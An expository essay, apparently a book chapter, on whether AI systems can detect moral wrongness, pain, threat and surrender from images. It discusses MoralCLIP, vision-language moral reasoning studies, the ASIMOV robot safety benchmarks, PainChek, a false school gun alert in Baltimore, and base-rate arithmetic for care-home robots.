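Lauer and colleagues call their results preliminary and conclude that the visual cortex encodes features relevant to moral content. It could do so without representing anything moral. If photographs of harm contain more wounds than photographs of fairness do, activity will differ between the two categories simply because wounds look different from handshakes. Each round of the test used a new person but the same photographs, so it does not establish that the patterns would carry over to new scenes. Väyrynen could accept all these findings and still maintain that people see the wounds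 but judge, rather than see, that something is wrong.

### MoralCLIP

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) adapts CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to give a picture and a suitable caption similar lists, so a photograph of a handshake and the words "two people shaking hands" get similar lists. Condez and colleagues wanted items with similar moral content to get similar lists too, even if they looked different.

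They did this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = (1 − λ) × CLIP loss + λ × moral loss

The number λ sets how much the moral part counts, and in the most successful version it was 0.4. The moral loss is large when the model places a picture and a text closer together, or further apart, than their moral labels warrant. The similarity of the labels is:

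2 × (number of labels they share ÷ number of different labels they have between them) − 1

The similarity between a picture and a text ranges from −1, when they share no labels, to 1, when their labels are identical. If the picture has the labels "care" and "loyalty" and the text has only "care", they share one label out of two, and the similarity is 0.

The database was too small for this kind of training, so Condez and colleagues first used it to train a classifier, which then labelled pictures from two large general collections. Of the resulting 15,000 picture-text pairs, 2,401 came from the database. The classifier, rather than people, supplied the moral labels for the other 12,599 (84%).

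For the test, Condez and colleagues held back 5% of the pairs and used the items from the database as queries. The model ranked other items by their similarity to each query, and an item counted as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The score reaches 100 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. When both the query and the results were pictures, MoralCLIP scored 71.68 and the original CLIP 42.06. When both were texts, the scores were 61.77 and 38.73. Training CLIP on the same pictures and captions without the moral labels raised the picture score only to 43.00, so the labels seem to account for most of the improvement.

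Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white pictures, while MoralCLIP returned scenes of companionship, people working together and two people talking. MoralCLIP does measure similarity differently, but the value of that change depends on the labels. Condez and colleagues checked the classifier against human annotators on 200 pictures, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The classifier scored 0.45 for care, 0.23 for fairness and 0.02 for authority. They conclude that it captures genuine moral patterns, which is plausible for care but hard to accept for authority. They also acknowledge that combining many people's ratings into one label averages out cultural differences in moral judgement.

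### From ratings to moral properties

MoralNet predicted the ratings of new photographs better than chance, which is evidence that a picture's content partly predicts how people will rate it on average. This would have been impossible if moral categories were unrelated to anything a camera records. The result does not refute the shapelessness thesis, which is only the claim that no single pattern covers every case.

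The way Crone and colleagues collected the photographs also probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is in everyday life. Contributors searched for pictures that represented theft or cruelty, so they had a reason to choose ones that were easy to recognise. Someone illustrating theft is more likely to pick a hand in a stranger's bag than an accountant at a desk. Such pictures resemble the prototypes in Rosch's experiments, such as a robin for the category of birds. A network could learn them well and still miss most embezzlement. It would also have little chance of learning that forgetting to invite someone to a party can be cruel, because the omission can't be photographed.

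Even a perfect score would show only that the network predicts ratings, not that it tracks moral properties. The test compares the network's output with people's opinions, but compares neither with whether an act was wrong. This matters less if morality is response-dependent, but even then the responses that count would usually be those of informed people, and the raters knew only what the photographs showed about the people in them.

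Accuracy on held-back pictures also does not show which features a network uses. Crone and colleagues point out that many people judge self-defence differently from unprovoked assault, even when both cause similar suffering. Suppose most photographs of fighting in a collection show unprovoked attacks, and the attackers usually have clenched fists. A network could learn to rely on the fists and still classify the held-back photographs accurately, because the same correlation holds there. It would then label a woman's self-defence against a mugger as wrong. The robot that relied on the staff tunic had the same fault. To detect it, researchers have to change what makes an act wrong and keep everything else the same.

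### Varying intention and self-interest

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment closer to this ideal in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Yang and colleagues generated 84,240 versions of moral dilemmas, each with a written description and a scene in the style of a sandbox video game. Their program could change one fact about a dilemma without changing the others.

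Three of these facts often affect people's moral judgements: whether the agent harms someone as a means to an end or only as a side effect (intention), whether the agent harms the victim directly or through an intermediary (personal force), and whether the agent benefits. Combining them gives eight versions of each of 23 dilemmas. Yang and colleagues also varied how many people would live or die, and characteristics such as their age, race and profession.

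Six models received the dilemmas in three formats. In the text format, a model received a short written description. In the caption format, it first described the picture and copied out the words in it, then decided based on what it had written. In the image format, it received the picture itself, which included the dilemma in writing.

The models chose very differently when they received images instead of text. With text, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time if acting would save one life for every ten lost, and 60% of the time if it would save ten for every one lost. With images, it chose to act between 30% and 35% of the time, whatever the ratio. Another model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, chose to act about 10% of the time with text and almost always with images.

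Yang and colleagues report the effects of intention and self-benefit in log odds. The table converts some of these effects into percentage changes in the odds that a model chooses to act.

| Model | What changes in the dilemma | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | Harm becomes a means, not a side effect | −34% | −21% | +6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harm becomes a means, not a side effect | no significant effect | −2% | +16% |
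| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | The agent benefits from acting | −16% | −5% | +58% |

If a model would otherwise act half the time, a 58% increase in the odds means it acts about 61% of the time. LLaMA-3.2-90B was less likely to act on text prompts if that meant using someone as a means, a reluctance many people share, but this reluctance disappeared with images.

In a separate analysis of trolley problems, in which an agent can sacrifice some people to save others, Yang and colleagues estimated how much different factors contributed to each model's choices. When images replaced captions, the contribution of the number of lives to Qwen3-VL-8B's choices fell from about 22% to less than 5%, while that of characteristics such as race, gender and profession rose from 58% to 95%.

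Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something in models that resembles people's fast, intuitive thinking. The results do not establish this, because a model given an image has to read the dilemma, interpret the scene and decide in one step. All six models could copy out the words in the pictures with more than 95% similarity, so misreading is an unlikely explanation, but a model that can copy a sentence may still not use it when deciding. The effect was not universal. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent across formats in several of the tests, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. All six models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

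The designers of the care-home robot might find that, in written cases, a model responds correctly to whether a carer meant to hurt a resident. The experiment still gives them a reason to repeat the test with pictures before they connect the model to a camera.

### Changes that should make no difference

Tracking also requires a verdict to stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 vision-language models from seven families. Each model received an image and a text that together described a situation, and judged whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The researchers then made small changes to the text, the conversation or the image that were meant to leave the moral facts unchanged, and recorded whether the verdict changed.

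On average, the models changed their verdicts in 40.3% of cases. Choosing between two verdicts at random would produce a change in 50%. The averages for individual models ranged from 26.6% to 54.4%, and larger or newer models were not reliably more stable. Liu and colleagues also tried three kinds of instruction intended to restore the original verdicts, such as asking a model to review its answer. These restored between 22% and 38% of the changed verdicts.

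Changes to the text or conversation altered between 41% and 64% of verdicts on average, and changes to the image altered between 12% and 27%, depending on the kind of change and the moral topic. The smaller effect of image changes does not show that the models base their moral judgements firmly on what the images show. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed less than 5% of its verdicts when the image changed, but about 91% after one kind of change to the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the stability of some older models to their limited ability to interpret images. A model that ignored images would never change its verdict because of one, but it would also fail to detect a resident falling over.

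Some of the altered versions added invented background to the situation, which Liu and colleagues designed not to affect the correct verdict. A defender of holism might reply that background often does affect what is right, so a few of the changed verdicts could be defensible. But verdicts also changed often when the model received no new information about the situation, and this reply does not apply to those cases.

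### ASIMOV and models for robots

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV is a set of tests for models that might control robots. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They took frames from videos of homes and offices, used an image generator to add something hazardous, and had a language model write several contexts and instructions for each picture. People then voted on whether the instructions were desirable. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that agree with theirs.

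In one picture, the image generator had added a chainsaw to an ordinary tabletop scene. Sermanet and colleagues consider an instruction to pick up the chainsaw and cut a leg off the table. Following it might be desirable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The picture is identical in both cases and doesn't show the robot's task, which determines the right answer. A classifier that takes only pictures as input, as MoralNet does, has to give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them, no matter how many images it has trained on. A vision-language model can give different answers because its text input can specify which robot it is.

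Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people in 83.6% of cases across the whole set. Sermanet and colleagues then gave it "constitutions", which are lists of written rules. With the best constitution, the model averaged 84.3% over two conditions, which is their headline figure. It scored 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% when the researchers told it to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. The rules therefore improved its score in normal use by about four percentage points.

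These scores are limited evidence of how well a model judges pictures because, as Sermanet and colleagues note, it could often judge the instruction without using the picture. Swinging a chainsaw around, for example, is a bad idea in almost any scene. They therefore made a smaller set by hand in which the answer depends on the picture. Whether it is safe to obey "Place finger under this", for instance, depends on what "this" is.

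*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 short computer-generated videos, all based on hospital injury reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in the written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. With videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a smaller drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Its answer was within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos.

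Another 164 cases combined a picture with a stated limit on what the robot could do, such as the heaviest object it could lift. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle safely, and they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors by training models to reason about the limits first.

Five people rated each written scenario and each video, and Jindal and colleagues discarded cases on which the raters disagreed too much. This is a reasonable way to get clear answers to score against, but it also removes many of the cases in which a robot would most need good judgement, so the scores may be higher than they would be in a real home.

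In April, after these tests, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a newer model for robots. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's blog post, Google's robotics models did 6% better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on written tasks based on injury reports and 10% better on video ones. Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims "significant gains" in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) makes a similar claim about monitoring human safety and mentions new tests of how the model resolves uncertainty. These are a developer's claims about its own products, and they concern performance on tests rather than how robots behave in people's homes.

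The injury questions in ASIMOV-2.0 are about morally relevant states, such as danger, not moral properties. A model that answered them perfectly would be useful when a resident is about to fall. But if a carer gently holds back a resident who is steady on her feet and wants to leave the room, the correct answer to "Is there a realistic risk of physical injury?" may be no, even though the carer is wronging her.

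## Detectors of pain, threat and surrender in use

A robot that cannot detect wrongness could still be useful if it detected facts that bear on whether an act is wrong. The right thing to do is often clear once a carer knows that a resident is in pain, a guard knows that a visitor means harm, or a soldier knows that an enemy has given up fighting. A robot would have to detect pain, threat and surrender from physical cues such as a grimace, the outline of a gun or raised hands. Care homes already use software that scores pain, and some schools use software that searches camera images for guns. The debate about surrender is mainly about what a machine would have to recognise.

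### Pain

Researchers can describe a grimace without using the word "pain". The Facial Action Coding System divides expressions into action units (AUs), each of which is the movement of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, give the formula for a clinically validated score, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

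AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and AU43, closed eyes, gets 0 or 1. Where the formula has "max", only the larger of the two scores counts, so the total runs from 0 to 16.

Suppose a resident's hip hurts as a carer turns her in bed. If she scores 3 for the brow, 2 for the cheeks, 4 for the eyelids, 1 for the nose, 2 for the lip and 1 for closed eyes, the index is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. A man squinting into low sun might score 3 for the brow and 4 for the eyelids, giving an index of 7, although he is not in pain.

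Scoring action units by hand is slow and takes long training, so researchers train networks to do it from pictures or video. Most of the faces in the training data are too young to represent people in long-term care, whose average age is over 83. One widely used collection shows healthy adults aged 20 to 65 reacting to painful heat. Wrinkles change how the action units look, and a stroke can partly paralyse a face. Taati and colleagues describe the leading model for older adults, which compares each face with the same person's face at rest, so that a permanently furrowed brow does not count as a lowered one. When they wrote, a trial was under way in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan.

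Taati and colleagues also generated 10,710 artificial faces, in matched pairs of one neutral and one expressive picture, covering two age groups and five ethnic groups. In tests on these faces, existing models worked much better for some groups than for others. Adding artificial faces of older people to the training data raised average precision on real clinical data by 2.4 percentage points. Average precision is high when a model ranks faces in pain above the others.

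Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the test. Chaisiriprasert and Patchsuwan (2025), in *A Weighted Facial Expression Analysis for Pain Level Estimation*, report 92.72% accuracy on pictures of only 25 people. A scoping review, *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, describes a network that distinguished the strongest heat pain from no pain with 73.2% accuracy in people whose faces it had not trained on, which was then a state-of-the-art result.

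*Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)* reports that the device detected pain in intensive care patients with a sensitivity of nearly 80% and a specificity of nearly 70%. It would therefore miss about one in five patients who were in pain and raise an alarm for about three in ten who were not.

Many nursing homes use an app called PainChek to assess pain in people with dementia. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on 2,125,022 PainChek assessments that staff carried out on 89,230 residents between 2018 and 2023. The app scans a resident's face for three seconds and checks it for nine signs of pain. A staff member then checks for 33 other signs, in areas such as voice, movement and sleep. Each sign found adds one point, and a total of 7 or more out of 42 counts as pain. The face scan can add at most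 nine points, so the assessment depends largely on a person who has watched the resident.

In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. They compared its scores with those from PAINAD, a short scale that an observer fills in by hand. The correlation was 0.53 when patients were at rest and 0.79 after they had moved. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two sets of scores have in common, about 28% at rest and 62% after movement.

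Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable for these patients. But at rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients, while only 14% of PainChek ratings did. A robot that called staff only when the PainChek total reached 7 would not have called them for many patients who were in pain according to PAINAD. Nobody knows which scale was more accurate, because the best evidence of pain is a person's own report, and these patients often could not give one. The study therefore compared one observer's score with another's, much as the image-rating experiments compared a network's output with people's opinions.

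Inferring emotions from faces also requires caution in general. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also show anger in many other ways, which vary with culture and situation, and they often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, so a scowl alone is not enough to conclude that someone is angry.

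Pain was not one of the six emotions, and it may be easier to detect. Sampson and colleagues cite research in which facial signs of pain were fairly consistent across painful conditions and distinguishable from other negative emotions. This is a good reason to expect more from a pain detector than from an anger detector, but the problem of the squinting man remains. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Processes and Comprehensive Multimodal Models in Pain Medicine* describes a study of 3,144 people with dementia in which the most common facial sign of severe pain was tightened eyelids, which squinting also causes.

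Pain can also leave the face unchanged. According to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025), older people are often stoical and reluctant to express pain. In moderate dementia, facial reactions remain but can be exaggerated. Pain may also appear as aggression, which staff then mistake for a psychiatric symptom and treat with the wrong medicine. A robot that looked only for grimaces could repeat this mistake. If a resident hit out when a carer moved her sore hip, the robot could treat the resident as the aggressor.

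### Threat

A gun should be easier to detect than pain because its shape is fairly constant. In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland introduced a system called Omnilert to search their security-camera images for guns. Its alerts go to trained safety staff, who confirm or cancel them. Staff are supposed to call the police only after confirming an alert.

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student holding a bag of Doritos was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The system issued an alert at 7.04 pm. By 7.06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17, the principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.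 The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Many of the officers had their guns drawn when they confronted the four teenagers. They made the students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. The students later sued the school system, the police and the company. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*, they allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's reviewers approved the image before sending it on. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of that report.

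The state's Inspector General for Education found that the system raised the false gun alert because of the position and angle of the student's hand, the Baltimore Banner reports. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. The company instead blamed the lighting on the snack packet and other problems with the image. If the inspector general is right, the system treated the way people hold guns as a sign of a gun, and people hold many other things that way.

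The inspector general also found that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the video, which could easily lead someone to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the message only after the police had left. The students instead allege in their complaint that the principal overrode the cancellation. On either account, people had corrected the machine's error 11 minutes before the principal passed it on.

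The inspector general found no bias in the software, which does not take race or gender into account. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part. He asks whether the principal would have reported white students. The finding about the software does not answer his question, because the principal reported the alert and the police drew their guns.

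Omnilert told CBS News that its system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). This is defensible, because the system is designed to miss fewer guns, even if that means many false alerts. Omnilert later told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun was the worst possible outcome (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*).

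Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County required staff to contact the police. The lawsuit describes the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That may overstate how often the software misidentified an object. An alert about a police officer's pistol, for instance, would correctly identify a gun but need no response. Detecting guns is therefore different from detecting threats, because an officer and an attacker can carry the same weapon.

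The system can also miss a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the school's gun detection system was working but issued no alert before the shooting began. An injured student is suing Omnilert, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. CBS News describes the gun as hidden, and a camera cannot detect a hidden gun. One miss does not show how often such systems fail, but it matters for judging them because a threat is most dangerous when someone is trying to conceal it.

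### One assault in a thousand scenes

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong in nearly all its alarms if what it detects is rare. The lawyer for the Baltimore County students says the county's schools get 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If both figures are right, each camera averages one false alert about every 2.2 years. Staff still have to deal with a dozen a day because there are so many cameras and so few guns.

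The same arithmetic applies to a robot that watches for assaults. Suppose its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, and that one scene in every 1,000 is an assault. In 100,000 scenes:

1. There are 100 assaults and 99,900 scenes without one.
2. The detector raises an alarm for 95% of the assaults, which is 95 correct alarms.
3. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the other scenes, which is 4,995 false alarms.
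4. It therefore raises 5,090 alarms in all, of which 95 are correct.

95 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

For every assault the robot detects, it raises an alarm over about 53 innocent scenes. If it responded to each alarm by pulling the carer away, it would commit far more assaults than it stopped. For at least half its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, it could raise no more than 95 false alarms in 99,900 innocent scenes, which would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

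The detector is still useful if staff treat an alarm only as a reason to check the scene. By checking the 5,090 flagged scenes, they would find 95 of the 100 assaults without having to watch the other 94,910. If each check took a minute, that would be about 54 minutes per assault found, which most care homes would surely think worthwhile. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only 5 of the 94,910 scenes without one contain an assault, or about one in 19,000.

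This depends on the staff continuing to look carefully after dozens of false alarms. A second automated check could reduce their load. If another detector with the same error rates examined the flagged scenes, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 90 assaults and 250 innocent scenes, so around 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the errors would probably not be independent, because a hold that one program misclassifies as an assault is likely to be misclassified by another. If the students' complaint is correct, even the company's human reviewers misread the picture from Kenwood.

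Pain is much more common than assault, so a pain detector can be less accurate than an assault detector and still have a larger share of correct alarms. Suppose that half the patients on a ward are in pain and a device has the 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity reported from intensive care. Of every 100 patients, it would correctly identify 40 as in pain and wrongly flag 15, so about 73% of its alarms would be correct. A false alarm would usually lead only to an unneeded visit from a nurse, although unnecessary painkillers can also do harm.

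### Surrender

The laws of war protect a combatant who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, asks whether an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, could recognise such an intention. He assumes that in some settings these weapons will be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. Critics dispute even this, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this as their core objection. Sparrow argues that a weapon might correctly identify an enemy soldier and still fail to notice that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and put his hands up.

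Part of this difficulty was technical. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light. Better cameras and networks can reduce that problem, but they do less to answer his other argument, that recognising surrender means recognising intentions.

He identifies three intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intends the enemy to perceive this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. The last intention is necessary because a sincere signal of surrender makes the soldier someone who may not be attacked, rather than merely reporting that status, much as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. Philosophers call such acts performative. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender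 in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a security-governance centre in Geneva, also treats intent as the first element of surrender.

The physical signs of surrender depend on who is surrendering, so a detector cannot rely on a single posture. A tank crew normally turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes out on deck, or it can communicate its surrender by underwater telephone. Aircraft have no widely agreed signal. Conventions also differ between countries, so two armies may not recognize the same signals.

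Soldiers can also fake surrender. Doing so in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime, and it may look exactly like real surrender until the shooting starts. If a weapon accepted every signal of surrender, enemy troops could raise their hands whenever it approached and pick up their rifles when it had gone. Yet a weapon that learned to distrust the signal would kill people who meant it. Sparrow adds that a weapon may have no way of taking prisoners, so troops who surrendered to it in good faith might later be entitled to fight again.

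The best reply is that people are bad at recognizing surrender too. Sparrow attributes this reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who made the argument about choosing targets in general. Frightened or careless soldiers sometimes shoot people who are trying to surrender. If soldiers miss 10 in every 100 surrenders and a machine misses 6, using the machine instead saves four lives, and rejecting it because it is imperfect seems perverse.

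Sparrow accepts that this argument should persuade anyone who thinks the rules of war exist to reduce harm. But others think each surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked. They could demand that the machine do as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, or even be nearly perfect, since machines need not share human limits. Sparrow does not decide between these standards.

Arkin's reply makes a persuasive case for the standard a machine should meet, but it does not show that any machine meets it. An average can also hide a pattern in the errors. Soldiers fail to recognise surrender for many reasons, whereas every copy of a weapon may fail in the same way. If the weapon's training data never included the signal a militia uses to surrender, it could miss every surrender by that militia and still have a better overall record than human soldiers.

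Armies could instead change the signal to suit the machine. Sparrow considers a radio beacon that would transmit an internationally agreed surrender signal. It might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but he thinks it wildly implausible that insurgents would equip every fighter with one. Weapons would also still have to recognise other surrender signals unless those signals no longer counted, which would be disastrous for a soldier who had lost his beacon. Sparrow finds it most promising to restrict autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat between tanks or aircraft, though this would greatly limit what the weapons could do.

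### From causes to conventions

A grimace is a useful sign of pain largely because pain helps to cause it. People can suppress or exaggerate a grimace, and other things can cause one, but the link between a lowered brow and pain doesn't depend on convention. A correlation between grimacing and pain measured in one hospital therefore has some chance of holding in another.

Physical detection captures only part of what makes someone a threat. A camera can register the light a gun reflects, but whether the gun threatens anyone depends on who is holding it and what they intend to do. Someone can also be a threat without a gun, or with one that is out of sight. To identify threats, even a perfect weapon detector would need information about roles and intentions, which a picture may not contain.

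No cause of this kind ties surrender to a particular movement. Raised hands mean surrender on a battlefield but celebration at a football match, and a submarine's crew can surrender without raising their hands. An enemy may also have a motive to fake the movement. These are reasons to expect the link between movement and surrender to be weaker than the correlations for PainChek, but Sparrow gives no error rates, so the two cannot be compared numerically.

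The link between a physical cue and a state generally weakens as the state depends more on meaning and convention, but people can also use conventions to strengthen it. A machine can detect a ship's surrender flags and lights more easily than a stoical person's pain, because navies chose signals that are visible from a distance and agreed on what they mean. A care home could similarly give each resident a button to press when she does not want a carer to hold her. The button would work only for residents who could reach it and remember its purpose, so staff and robots could never treat an unpressed button as consent.

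## Whether learning new correlations helps

When a detector misclassifies a snack packet as a gun, or misses a signal of surrender that was absent from its training data, engineers can retrain it with those cases included. Whether this works depends on why the detector failed. The table sorts the main causes, using the care-home robot as the example.

| Cause of failure | Example | Effect of more learning |
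|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Every helper in the recordings wore a tunic, so the robot relied on the tunic | Repairs it, if the new recordings include helpers in other clothes |
| A new kind of case | The home buys a hoist, and no recording shows one in use | Repairs it once people have labelled some scenes with the hoist |
| A changed link between cue and verdict | A raised arm used to mean distress, but since an exercise class began it usually means stretching | Repairs it, if recent recordings count for more than old ones |
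| A missing cue | The resident refused help this morning, out of the robot's hearing | No repair until the robot has access to that information |
| Wrong labels | The raters think it acceptable to hold residents down at mealtimes | Makes the robot reproduce the mistake more exactly |

The hoist and the raised arm are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use, but they need different treatment. The old recordings are still correct after the hoist arrives, so the robot can keep them and add new ones. After the raised arm changes meaning, the old recordings are misleading, and the robot may do better if its designers delete some of them.

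Collecting more labels for each recording helps correct errors that raters make independently. Suppose each rater carelessly mislabels 20% of recordings, independently of the others. The majority verdict of five raters is then wrong only about 6% of the time, and adding raters lowers this further. But if all the raters believe it is acceptable to hold residents down at mealtimes, they will agree on the wrong label however many of them there are.

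### Residents who practise going down

In the earlier care-home calculation, a robot that judged only by whether the carer was holding the resident could do worse than a coin toss, because the correlation between holding and wrongness was 1 − 2p. Suppose the robot now also uses its camera to detect whether the resident's hips are dropping quickly, which in the training recordings happened only when she was falling. The robot learns that the carer acts wrongly when exactly one of these two cues is present, and this rule is correct in every training case.

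Then a physiotherapist starts teaching some residents to lower themselves to the floor in a controlled way, which looks like falling on camera. The residents have asked to do it alone. If a carer grabs one of them, she is using force that the resident neither needs nor wants, but the robot wrongly classifies the grip as help. If she stands back as asked, the robot wrongly reports neglect.

If 40% of all scenes look like falls, and a quarter of those are practice, the robot errs in:

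0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10% of scenes

Recordings of the practice sessions do not help by themselves. The robot has only two cues, and both have the same values in a practice session as in a real fall, so it has to treat the two situations alike. Real falls are three times as common, so the robot's current rule is already the most accurate one available.

If practice became more popular, retraining could make the robot more dangerous. Suppose 60% of the scenes that look like falls are practice. The old rule would then be wrong in 24% of all scenes. This error rate counts an unwanted hand on the arm and a broken hip equally, so retraining could reduce it to 16% by making the robot treat every apparent fall as practice. The robot would then approve of a carer who stood by while a resident really fell.

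A further cue can fix the original problem. If the residents always practise on a blue mat, and nobody goes down on the mat for any other reason, a robot that learns to check for the mat is right in every scene again. It goes wrong when someone practising on the mat loses her balance. Mat scenes are 10% of all scenes, so if this happens in one in 20 of them, the robot errs in 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of all scenes. It makes a twentieth as many mistakes as before, but each time it mistakes a real fall for practice, so it approves of a carer who does nothing and condemns one who catches the resident. Flailing arms might serve as a fourth cue, but the robot would still err when a resident fell without flailing.

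Philosophers disagree about whether such a series of cues must end. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that wrong acts share a pattern, the series ends, though perhaps only after a great many cues. Dancy sees no reason to expect a finite list. A care home doesn't need the series to end, as long as the remaining errors become rare enough and aren't the most serious ones.

### A billion combinations

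Adding cues seems to create a different problem, because each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty cues can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. A robot that saw a new combination every second would need 34 years to see them all.

A learner that generalises does not have to. Suppose the carer acts wrongly when exactly one of two cues is present, as before, but the robot has to find out which two of the 30 matter. There are 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 possible pairs. If the cues vary at random and independently, each labelled recording contradicts any given wrong pair half the time. After n recordings, the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit is:

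434 ÷ 2ⁿ

After 10 recordings this is about 0.4, and after 20 it is about 0.0004. Twenty recordings will therefore almost certainly identify the right pair, even though they cover only 20 of about a billion combinations.

This saving depends on the designers' correct assumption that the true rule was one of only 435. If any verdict could go with any combination, 20 recordings would give the robot no information about the combinations they left out. The cues also have to vary separately. If the mat never appears without the physiotherapist, even a million recordings will not show which of the two matters. So 20 scenes chosen for variety can often teach a robot more than a year of recordings of ordinary afternoons.

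Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a program for a type of medical dilemma that involves three prima facie duties, meaning duties that other duties can outweigh. The duties could combine in 18 ways. They report that four training cases were enough for the program to form a principle that covered the other 14. But the program started from dilemmas already described in terms of duties. A robot with a camera would first have to work out which duties a scene involved.

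### Jack, Jill and learned prototypes

Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists such as Dancy to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without a pattern to learn. Dancy replied that artificial neural networks might show how. Guarini tested this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) by training a network on simple moral cases.

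Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the experiment. The network was trained on 22 cases, including one where Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which counted as permissible, and one where he kills her and makes a lot of money, which did not. It then classified 38 further cases fairly well. But unless the training cases with Jack and Jill in each role matched exactly, it could acquire a bias for or against one sex. It also could not state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts.

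Guarini concluded that a network might manage to classify moral cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more of a problem. The care-home robot has to reclassify when the practice sessions begin, because it must withdraw a verdict it used to give about scenes that look the same as before.

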